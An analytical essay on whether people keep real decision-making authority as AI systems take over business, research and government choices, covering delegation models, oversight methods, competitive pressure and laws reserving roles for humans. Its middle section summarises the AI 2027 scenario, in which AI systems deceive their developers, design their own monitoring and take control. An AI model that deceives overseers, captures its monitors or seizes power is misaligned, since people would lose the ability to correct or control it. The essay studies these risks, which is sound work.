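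The situation is less clear when people use AI to check AI. The model assumes that a human who checks learns the truth for herself. If she relies instead on what another copy of the AI tells her, she may feel well informed while still deferring to it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world".

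Urgency has much the same effect as overload. In another version of the model, the human can delay a project to investigate it, but every day of delay costs her profit. The sooner the project will become obsolete, the less she investigates, and if α is high enough she approves it without investigating at all. The experiment with medical experts only partly supports this. Time pressure made the errors from following wrong advice larger, but not more frequent.

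### Choosing from the AI's list

A manager can study every recommendation and still lose real authority if the AI decides which options she sees. Aghion and Tirole's model leaves this out. It assumes that a human who checks learns about every possible project and can choose one the AI never mentioned, but real managers mostly compare the options they are given.

For example, a retailer's software might assess 40 sites for a new shop and give the manager a shortlist of three. She visits all three, studies the costs and picks the best. She has used her own judgment, but only on the three sites left after the software ruled out 37. If two of the three are obviously poor, the software has in effect chosen the site.

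Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal right to sign off on decisions. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, adds that some of this authority belongs to the company that built the AI. The vendor's training limits what the system will recommend, and customers can't see or change that training. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because a manager relies on a system that already reflects someone else's decisions.

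To measure those limits, Park gave AI models 20 business dilemmas with two options each. Park then changed the context, for example by adding a crisis or pressure from competitors, to see whether the models' recommendations would change. A version of Meta's Llama that had been through alignment training, which teaches a model its developer's values, was much less likely to change its recommendation than a version without it. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid. The training also changed whose interests came first when the models ranked a company's stakeholders.

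The experiments involved no managers, so they don't show how often people would accept these recommendations. Some of the rigidity is desirable, since few companies would want an AI that abandons safety whenever a competitor gets ahead. But a manager who thinks she is weighing customers' interests against employees' may be approving a balance the vendor set.

In some jobs people don't even have a choice. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems. The doctors said they still made the final decision. The bankers had to explain loan decisions made by an automated system, and in management the AI's recommendations had become the expected course of action. Lee and colleagues call it an "accountability-authority asymmetry" when workers must answer for outcomes they no longer decide. The sample is small, but a chief executive who answers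 to shareholders for her AI's strategy would be in much the same position as the bankers.

### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people who must approve every action an AI takes will eventually do so without real review. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they see only a limited role for this approach and for the opposite extreme, relying entirely on the AI's training to make it behave. They think the most useful methods lie in between, and many of these already exist in other fields.

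Companies can audit an AI before and after they deploy it, and monitor it while it works. They can give it access only to the data and tools it needs, which security engineers call "least privilege". They can install circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Designers can also make an AI's actions reversible and have it refer risky or uncertain decisions to a person.

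Narayanan and Kapoor expect more of people's work to involve controlling AI, and compare this to the way factory jobs changed from manual labour to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more time specifying what AI should do. They think market forces will drive most of the change, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good for business.

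The experiments offer some support for giving people and AI separate jobs. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations performed better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had divided the work this way in advance. Dividing the work could also improve performance without leaving people any important decisions.

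Limiting an AI's permissions can make it safer and still leave it with more real authority. Aghion and Tirole mention that a boss can bring a subordinate's choices closer to her own by restricting what he may do, which raises α. Suppose an AI has an e of 0.95 and an α of 0.6, so that it would decide 54% of cases if the human judged it correctly. If a spending cap and a list of approved suppliers raise α to 0.9, she will check less and the AI will decide 81%. Checking less is reasonable because the AI's remaining mistakes do her less harm. She keeps real authority over the limits and over any decision outside them, but has less within them.

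Circuit breakers mostly catch failures. They stop a system when it exceeds a limit someone set in advance, but not when it merely makes a decision the owner didn't want. An AI could take a family firm into a profitable business that the family dislikes without triggering a circuit breaker. People regain some authority when they decide whether to restart a stopped system, if they can work out what went wrong.

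Audits can do more when reversing a decision costs less. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts without permission and his boss can stop him later, at a price. Suppose that reversing a decision costs $10,000. The boss will do it to avoid a loss of $50,000 but not a loss of $5,000, so the subordinate has real authority over decisions that would lose her less than $10,000. If designers make actions easier to undo and the cost falls to $1,000, the boss regains real authority over the $5,000 decisions. Of the methods that Narayanan and Kapoor list, reversibility therefore does the most to restore real authority over individual decisions.

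It might not be worth reversing any single $5,000 loss, but a thousand of them add up to $5 million. A company whose audit revealed the pattern could change the AI's instructions once and avoid the next thousand. People would then have real authority over the policy, though not over the decisions made under it. A board controls a human chief executive in roughly the same way. It sets the strategy and can dismiss her, and few people would say it has no power.

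The auditor needs her own view of what the AI should have done, however. She can form one by judging a random sample of cases before she sees the AI's decisions. If she would have chosen differently in 40 cases out of 100, she has been trusting the AI too much. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations continually adjust an AI's authority as they learn how well it performs. That would correct misjudged trust, but it would also justify giving the AI more authority if it did well.

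Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people as well as the AI's work. In their "comprehension audits", an independent auditor would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, they would have to stop work on it until they could, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything. In the model, the audits prevent E from falling too low. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes the right to continue AI development depend on such a test. The audits would also slow companies' work.

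They argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. That seems too strong, because a person who approves good recommendations without understanding them may still get good results, as the human in the model does. But she isn't using her own judgement, and a company that describes her approval as human control is misleading people.

Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right about jobs but wrong about authority. Someone who responds to alerts all day works in AI control but decides little, while the person who sets the AI's goals and limits may decide a great deal. A company could employ thousands of people to answer alerts and a handful to set goals, and those few might choose from options the AI drafted.

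It is hard to tell from a company's records how much authority its people still have. One measure Aghion and Tirole suggest is how often a boss overrules her subordinates. If α is the chance that the human and the AI prefer the same project, the human overrules the mediocre AI in 14% of cases and the excellent one in about 0.5%. But she would also overrule a bad AI very rarely if she had stopped checking, and subordinates may avoid proposing things they expect her to reject.

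A company could learn more by planting recommendations and seeing which its managers reject. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related proposal, in which AI developers direct an AI to sabotage research and see whether their oversight systems detect it. Catching sabotage would show that oversight can stop failures. To test whether managers have real authority, the company would also have to plant competent plans for the wrong goal, such as a well-argued proposal to enter a market the board has decided to avoid.

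## Whether competition forces the handover

A company that finds its managers approving whatever its AI proposes could give them more time to think, but it might then lose customers to rivals that let AI decide in minutes. Cotra raised this worry about chief executives, and many people who expect AI to take over important decisions rely on some version of this argument.

The argument is that once AI can make some kind of decision faster and more cheaply than people, a few companies will let it. The others will lose customers and investors to those companies until they do the same, even though every company might have preferred that none did. If this is right, people's reluctance to hand over a role hardly matters. Competition would push the chance that a capable system is authorised close to 100%, and the date of the handover would depend almost entirely on capability.

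### A game between two firms

Suppose each of two firms can keep its decisions with people or delegate them to AI. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the owners, counting both profit and any value they place on staying in control. Firm A's number comes first.

| | Firm B keeps human decision | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps human decision | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

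If Firm B keeps humans in charge of its decisions, Firm A gets 4 by delegating to AI and 3 by not delegating. If Firm B delegates, Firm A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. Delegating is better by 1 either way, and Firm B faces the same choice. So both delegate and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each. A promise not to delegate wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

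Now suppose the law makes firms pay for harm their AI's decisions cause, and each firm expects to pay 1.5 if it delegates.

| | Firm B keeps human decision | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps human decision | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| Firm A delegates | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A firm now does better by 0.5 if it keeps humans making the decisions, whatever the other firm does. Any cost above 1 has this effect, because a firm gains 1 by delegating. Both firms therefore keep human decision-making and end up with 3 each, and neither pays the 1.5. Firms in this position might lobby for the law.

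The result depends heavily on the payoffs. The firms regret delegating only because each gets 2 when both delegate and 3 when neither does. That could happen if their advantages cancel out and leave them with the costs and the loss of control. If AI made better decisions, both might get 3.5 after delegating and have nothing to regret. AI also has to be good enough for delegating to benefit a firm at all. Luna's record at Andon Market suggests that an AI-run shop is not yet much of a threat to one with a human manager.

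AI companies may already be in a similar position. OpenAI is still building an automated researcher, although its chief scientist has called for a slowdown. A firm that wanted 3 each but refused to settle for 1 would behave this way, but so would a firm whose leaders disagreed with one another.

The numbers also include only the owners' gains and losses. When both firms delegate, some of what they lose may reach customers as lower prices, so the public could benefit from a handover that the firms regret. This benefit to customers is one reason governments usually forbid rivals to agree not to compete.

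### Markets and states that stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public would eventually lose as well. It says economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending around 70%. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, customers would have less money and strikes would have less force.

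Cost and training time, as well as speed, push firms to replace people with AI. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, but a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, and face few equivalent costs for AI. Firms that expect to automate a job may stop training people for it well before the AI is ready, which makes automation harder to avoid later.

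Kulveit and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to governments, which have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens' consent. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also depend less on that consent. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and automating their work would weaken this restraint on governments. Elections could continue and politicians could keep their formal authority, but they would lose much of their real authority if they asked AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

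This matters for the game because a government has to set the liability cost and keep it high enough. If AI companies grow rich and lobby the cost down from 1.5 to 0.8, delegating becomes worthwhile again. The same happens if the cost stays at 1.5 but better AI raises the gain from delegating from 1 to 2. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more valuable the activity a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it. They don't think sharing out AI's profits would solve the problem either, because people would depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

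The paper explains how people could lose influence but doesn't measure how quickly this is happening or show that firms with strict human oversight are already failing. The comparison with oil states also includes a more hopeful case. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. However, Norway still needs its people to work, and Kulveit and his co-authors worry about a state that doesn't need its people's work.

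*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The objection is reasonable for the later stages, since a society in which people were losing their incomes and influence might not keep building data centres smoothly. It is weaker for the early stages, because competition could move a company's purchasing or investment decisions to AI as soon as AI made them well enough, even if progress then stopped.

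### Autonomy for a system that seems aligned

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which competition and deception combine. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI, Agent-4, for its research. In October 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers report signs that Agent-4 is working against them and ask the company to stop using it. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear.

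Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 hides this and gives the committee excellent reasons to trust it. It offers to run power plants and data centres more efficiently, develop profitable products and help win the race with China. The committee grants it more autonomy and keeps a monitoring system that Agent-5 largely designed. People who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who do. Agent-5 persuades military leaders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they put aside their discomfort about removing humans from decisions. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing.

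In the "race" ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions by mid-2028, but the authorities almost always give it. By late 2029 leaders only appear to lead, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

People authorise most of this handover themselves, one step at a time, and each step looks sensible given what they believe. Like the human in Aghion and Tirole's model, they trust the AI too much and so rarely check it. Competition matters most at the committee's vote, when stopping would mean giving up a two-month lead. After that, Agent-5's skill at falsely reassuring people contributes to the handover at least as much as competition does. A reader who doubts that AI will deceive people this well can reject the later steps and still worry about the vote.

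*AI 2027* also has a second ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 the other way and the company eventually shuts Agent-4 down. If two votes can change the result, competition hasn't removed the choice, though it has severely limited it. In that ending, the President has to shut down rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain to protect its lead. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown but struggled to find one that seemed realistic.

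Lifland now expects several companies to be closer together than they are in the story. That would leave each of them less time to stop and investigate a warning sign. He also thinks a single company would be somewhat less likely to end up with most of the power, because the others could check it.

### Whether anyone can refuse

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) leave far less room for choice in *The future of AI is already written*. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They call the decision between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them a "false choice", because systems that do the whole job will be much more competitive. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They expect any country that refuses to adopt AI to fall far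 behind.

Much of their evidence concerns inventions that different people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. This is good evidence that if one inventor refuses to develop a technology, another will probably develop it. It is much weaker evidence about who makes decisions once the technology exists. For example, a country can build nuclear weapons because its rivals have them and still reserve the decision to use them for a few people.

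Barnett and his co-authors address two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries were able to restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and other sources were adequate substitutes, and that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. Technologies without good substitutes have been harder to stop. For example, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years.

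These exceptions limit the argument more than its title suggests. If competition defeats restrictions only when a technology offers a quick, large advantage that nothing else can match, the same condition should apply to each decision a company might hand over to AI. The obvious substitute for full automation is AI that does most of the work while people still make the important decisions.

That substitute might be very good. In the earlier example, AI cut a 1,000-hour research project to about 20 hours, including 10 that people spent on the most important decisions. If a rival automated those 10 hours too, at the same hundredfold speed, it would finish in about 10 hours. Being twice as fast is a real advantage, so competition could push organizations to automate even the last human decisions. But the rival gains only if its AI chooses questions about as well as people do.

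Barnett and colleagues also accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, even if they can't prevent it. For anyone forecasting whether people will be in charge in 2040, a delay of 20 years could matter more than what happens in the end.

Others object to the idea that the outcome is fixed. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can influence which technologies develop faster. Kulveit accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now, but argues that Mechanize's argument leaves out the possibility that coordination could improve. He is not optimistic about competition, as *Gradual Disempowerment* shows, so a person can think that competition pushes strongly towards a handover without thinking that a handover is inevitable.

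Kulveit also accuses the Mechanize writers of inventing justifications for harmful work. Their business does give them an interest in the conclusion, and they end the essay by advertising for engineers. This is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong.

### Whether careless AI is bad business

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition works against human oversight only in its strictest form, where a person approves every action. They expect people to keep control in other ways, because badly controlled AI will do poorly in the market and regulators can penalize it where markets fail.

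They base this partly on history. Companies in the garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and aviation industries once sacrificed safety to compete, because workers and customers bore much of the cost and could not easily judge the danger. Governments responded with inspections, standards and liability, and this competition ended once companies had to bear the costs of poor safety themselves. The 1.5 in the game represents the same change.

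Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously poor safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, though Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not yet clear how much this will hurt the company. They believe Waymo succeeded partly because of its safety.

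Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla's case was unresolved when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Waymo also started early and had Google's money, so it could be patient. The comparison doesn't show that the market alone rewards safety either. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role "small but helpful", yet Cruise might have kept expanding if no regulator had been willing to revoke its licence.

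More importantly, all four companies were trying to hand driving over to AI. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's success suggests that companies that hand over a task carefully can beat those that do it carelessly, but it doesn't show that companies that keep people in charge of the task can beat those that don't. Waymo's staff still decide where the cars operate and when to withdraw them, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of control, but no person decides when each car should brake.

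Both firms in the game still delegate if they can do so safely. Suppose safety work costs a firm 0.2 and reduces its expected liability from 1.5 to 0.3. Delegating then costs 0.5 in total, so a firm that delegates gets 3.5 instead of 3 when its rival keeps human decision-making, and 1.5 instead of 1 when its rival delegates. Liability stops firms from competing by cutting safety, but they still hand decisions over to AI. It protects people from bad decisions, and preserves human decision-making only where AI is still too unreliable to replace it.

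Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the handover to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex system, built by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

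The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. But many doctors ask the chatbot whether they have missed anything and then decide for themselves, so the study is better evidence that doctors are adopting AI quickly than that they are handing decisions over to it. Aggressive users also have to succeed to set the pace. The self-driving car company Cruise was aggressive, and its failure probably made other companies more careful.

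### Harms that liability misses

Liability works best when a harm is obvious, quick and easy to trace. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, investigators know whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media has been different. TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms cause, so it is hard to hold any company responsible.

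Harm from a company's strategy is probably harder to prove than harm from a car, and more like harm from a social media feed. If an AI closes a factory and the town around it declines, residents would struggle to prove that a human executive would have kept it open. Suppose that delegation in the game causes outsiders harm worth 1.5, but they can prove only half of it. The firm then expects to pay 0.75, and delegating is again the better choice. Kulveit and his co-authors worry most about the public losing its influence over the economy, and damages for that would be even harder to recover because no single company causes the loss.

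Delay weakens liability too. A firm that expects to pay the full 1.5 in ten years, and discounts future costs by 10% a year, values that cost at about 0.58 today. An executive who plans to leave in three years may ignore it. Regulators can step in earlier, but they need time to learn what to require. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety. They accept that regulators might act too late if companies adopted AI very quickly in important roles, although they had seen no example of this when they wrote.

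Competition between countries is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. They argue that a country which lets companies use unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself, so it has little reason to race. They compare this to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race and was restricted in many countries after a public backlash. They explicitly leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This limit is sensible for their essay, but it leaves their reply incomplete, because the AI Futures Project counts the military among the three groups whose use of AI matters most, along with governments and AI companies.

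The game shows why military competition is different. Suppose two states each expect that delegating military decisions to AI would cause accidents that lower their own payoff by 1.5. With the original numbers, both would keep these decisions with humans. But a state that holds back while its rival delegates might lose a war, so suppose it gets 0 instead of 1. Each state still does better to hold back if its rival does, getting 3 rather than 2.5, but now does better to delegate if its rival delegates, getting 0.5 rather than 0.

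Either outcome can now last. Both states keep decisions in human hands if each trusts the other to do so, and both delegate to AI if they don't. Fear that the other will delegate could be enough to cause the handover, even though both states would be far better off keeping humans in charge. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterparts exploit this fear. Two companies in the same position could rely on a court to enforce an agreement, but rival states would need a treaty and a way to check compliance.

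### Whether such a handover is a choice

When two firms delegate and both regret it, each has still made a choice, because its board authorised the AI and could have refused. How real that choice was depends on how much the firm would have lost by refusing. A family firm with loyal customers might accept a payoff of 1 instead of 2 for many years, but a firm with large debts might not survive the first year. Kulveit and his co-authors cite Dafoe, who argues that actors can be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while even though competition constrains what happens overall.

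However, the firms did not choose this result together, so it need not reflect how much they like it. Suppose both come to dislike a world in which everyone delegates, so that it is worth only 1.5 to each of them instead of 2. They will still delegate, because 1.5 is better than 1. So if most companies had handed decisions to AI, that would be poor evidence that their owners wanted this, and even weaker evidence that the public did.

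Some people want the handover. Barnett and his co-authors think full automation would be desirable as well as inevitable, and in 2025 Altman was eager for an AI to run OpenAI. A company that delegates out of enthusiasm has chosen freely, but its choice makes refusing harder for competitors, and companies that follow later may have very little choice.

A government that could set the cost of delegating above 1, and knows what will happen otherwise, has a choice about the result. If it does nothing, it bears some responsibility for the handover, even though it never authorised an AI system to do anything. Two rival states have no government above them, so they can choose the result only by agreeing on it.

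## Laws and public preferences that reserve roles for people

A government can keep people in charge by making delegation expensive, or by reserving a role for a human by law, however good the AI is. Many such laws already exist, though lawmakers wrote some of the most important ones without AI in mind. These laws mostly protect formal authority, because a court can easily check who holds a seat or signed a letter but can rarely tell whose judgement lay behind a decision.

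### Directors and chief executives

About two-thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, which requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a machine. Kazakhstan's wealth fund could not have given its AI system, SKAI, a vote on a Delaware board. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" that board, so directors can leave daily management to someone else, such as a chief executive.

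The natural-person rule does not expressly extend to chief executives. The Delaware Code leaves officers' titles and duties to a company's bylaws or a board resolution, and does not require a president or a treasurer. California's statute on officers does not expressly require them to be human either, according to the National Law Review. But both states' laws refer to a "person" holding several offices, and an AI system is not legally a person, so a court might treat the appointment of an AI chief executive as void.

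A board could put an AI in charge in practice by appointing a human chief executive who carries out the AI's decisions, but its directors would take some legal risk. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers, or on experts chosen with reasonable care. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, argues that the state's law does not adequately address reliance on AI. The risk may not deter many boards, since they could pay a consultant to endorse the AI's report and then rely on the consultant.

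Delaware's limited liability companies, a more flexible kind of business, don't need a board. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that someone could set up such a company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving it with no human owner. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only one director of each company to be a natural person, and other companies can fill the remaining seats. Parliament passed a ban on most of these corporate directors in 2015, but it had not taken effect ten years later. An AI system can't be a director whether or not the ban takes effect, because it is not a legal person.

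British law does more than Delaware's natural-person rule to address who actually makes decisions. It requires directors to exercise independent judgement, and it treats a person whose instructions the board usually follows as a "shadow director", who can owe the company a director's duties. An AI system cannot be a shadow director because it isn't a person, but a human director who approved everything it proposed might be breaching the duty of independent judgement. Proving a breach would require showing that she had not thought about the proposals, which is seldom clear from board minutes.

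### Inventors

US and British patent law reserve the title of inventor for people. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing light that he said his AI system, DABUS, had invented by itself. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US federal appeals court ruled that an inventor must be a natural person, because the Patent Act calls the inventor an "individual". The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023.

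The American court left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help, so its ruling affects fully automated research most. If an AI system found a new drug with no human contribution to the invention, the company might be unable to patent it, and could lose far more than it saved by removing the scientists. This gives companies an incentive to keep people involved, but also to exaggerate what those people did. Patent examiners see the application, not the months of work before it, so much depends on the honesty of the people who sign, as it does with the rules on scientific authorship.

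### Decisions about individuals

Some laws reserve a decision for people rather than a job title. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust its output too much), override its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

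An amendment has delayed Article 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, firing and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not list setting a company's strategy as a high-risk use, and it exempts AI built solely for scientific research. So even once Article 14 applies, it will do little about Cotra's chief executives or an automated AI researcher.

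Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene.

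In 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. In effect, the court attributed the loan refusal to the scoring software, even though a bank employee had formally made it.

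California has written a similar distinction into employment law. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, using the same data or other evidence such as personnel files and interviews. The employer can't use the result if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and does not define "primarily relies".

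Andon Labs would probably have met the review requirement when it dismissed Luna's employee in San Francisco for lateness, because its staff reviewed the recommendation and the employee's attendance record supported it. A harder case is a warehouse where software selects the slowest 50 of 2,000 workers for dismissal. A manager could satisfy the law, at least on a lenient reading, by confirming from the data that those 50 were the slowest. But the software would have set speed as the test, and the manager would never have looked at the other 1,950 workers.

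The penalty is small, at $500 per violation, but CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says the state can also order an employer to reinstate a worker. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that guarantees certain wages, conditions and protections, so workers can in some cases trade away the requirement for a human reviewer.

Newsom signed related laws at the same time. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. Another stops lawyers from handing their core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

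### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

A growing number of American states have considered the broader barrier of declaring that AI can never be a legal person. Legal persons, which include companies, can own property, make contracts and be sued. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022, and four of those bills have become law. The first, Idaho's, was meant mainly to block legal rights for animals and nature. A bill in Washington State listed AI alongside weather and atmospheric gases.

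| State | What the law or bill denies to AI | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Legal personhood | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Legal personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Legal personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Legal personhood | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Legal personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, then stalled |
| Ohio | Legal personhood, marriage, property and corporate office | In committee |

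The Tennessee law shows that such a rule can fall well short of its sponsors' aims. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gave companies' experiments with AI chief executives as one reason for the bill. But according to FastDemocracy's summary, the enacted law only clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include AI. That would stop an AI chief executive only if some other law required a chief executive to be a person. AI Frontiers makes the same point about the four enacted laws generally, which leave open whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation.

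The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would close that gap by barring AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company and voiding any such appointment. Bills in Missouri and Wisconsin contained similar lists, but neither had become law by September 2026. The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs the committee considering it and seven other AI bills. In November he told reporters that none of the eight was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Any that lawmakers don't pass by mid-December will lapse.

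Even if Ohio passed the bill, a human chief executive could take her whole strategy from an AI. The bill would make her company responsible for any resulting harm and require it to supervise the system properly. Blame is one of legislators' main concerns. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies shifting blame for accidents "onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). California has addressed this concern without mentioning personhood. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

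These liability rules keep someone answerable for an AI's decisions, which may encourage closer oversight, but they don't require that person to make the decisions. According to AI Frontiers, a court might also struggle to find any human at fault if an advanced agent pursued its own goals and harmed someone. Some scholars think the agent would be easier to hold to account if it were allowed to own property, which it could then lose. AI Frontiers acknowledges that this would also give AI systems a legal way to accumulate wealth.

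### Ministers and nuclear weapons

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them free of corruption. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and only adult citizens qualify. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

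Diella does not legally hold the office. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so he is accountable for its decisions. This is close to the reverse of Cotra's "CEOs on paper", because the AI has the title while a person holds the formal authority. Diella's actual authority depends on how often officials reject its assessments of bids.

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most consequential reservation of a role for people, but it is not a law or a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement since Biden left office. If both states prefer to keep people in charge, the statement may still help a little by giving each some reason to believe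 that the other will.

The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warnings and recommendations that lead up to it. A president might have only minutes to respond to an AI system's report of incoming missiles. The president would formally make the decision, but the report could largely determine it because there would be no time to investigate.

### What people object to

Public opinion could keep people in important roles even where the law does not. Sandle (2026) reports in *Who should lead in the age of AI?* that Canadians are cautious about giving executive jobs to algorithms. Sandle expects wide acceptance of AI that improves executives' decisions, but warns that replacing executives entirely could damage a company's reputation enough to outweigh the gains.

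Workers' views of AI bosses are harder to interpret. A third of workers believe an AI boss would make them more productive (Cawley, 2026). But a worker who believes this could still dread having one, perhaps because it would watch them constantly. The other two-thirds don't necessarily object to an AI boss, since some may expect it to make no difference to their productivity.

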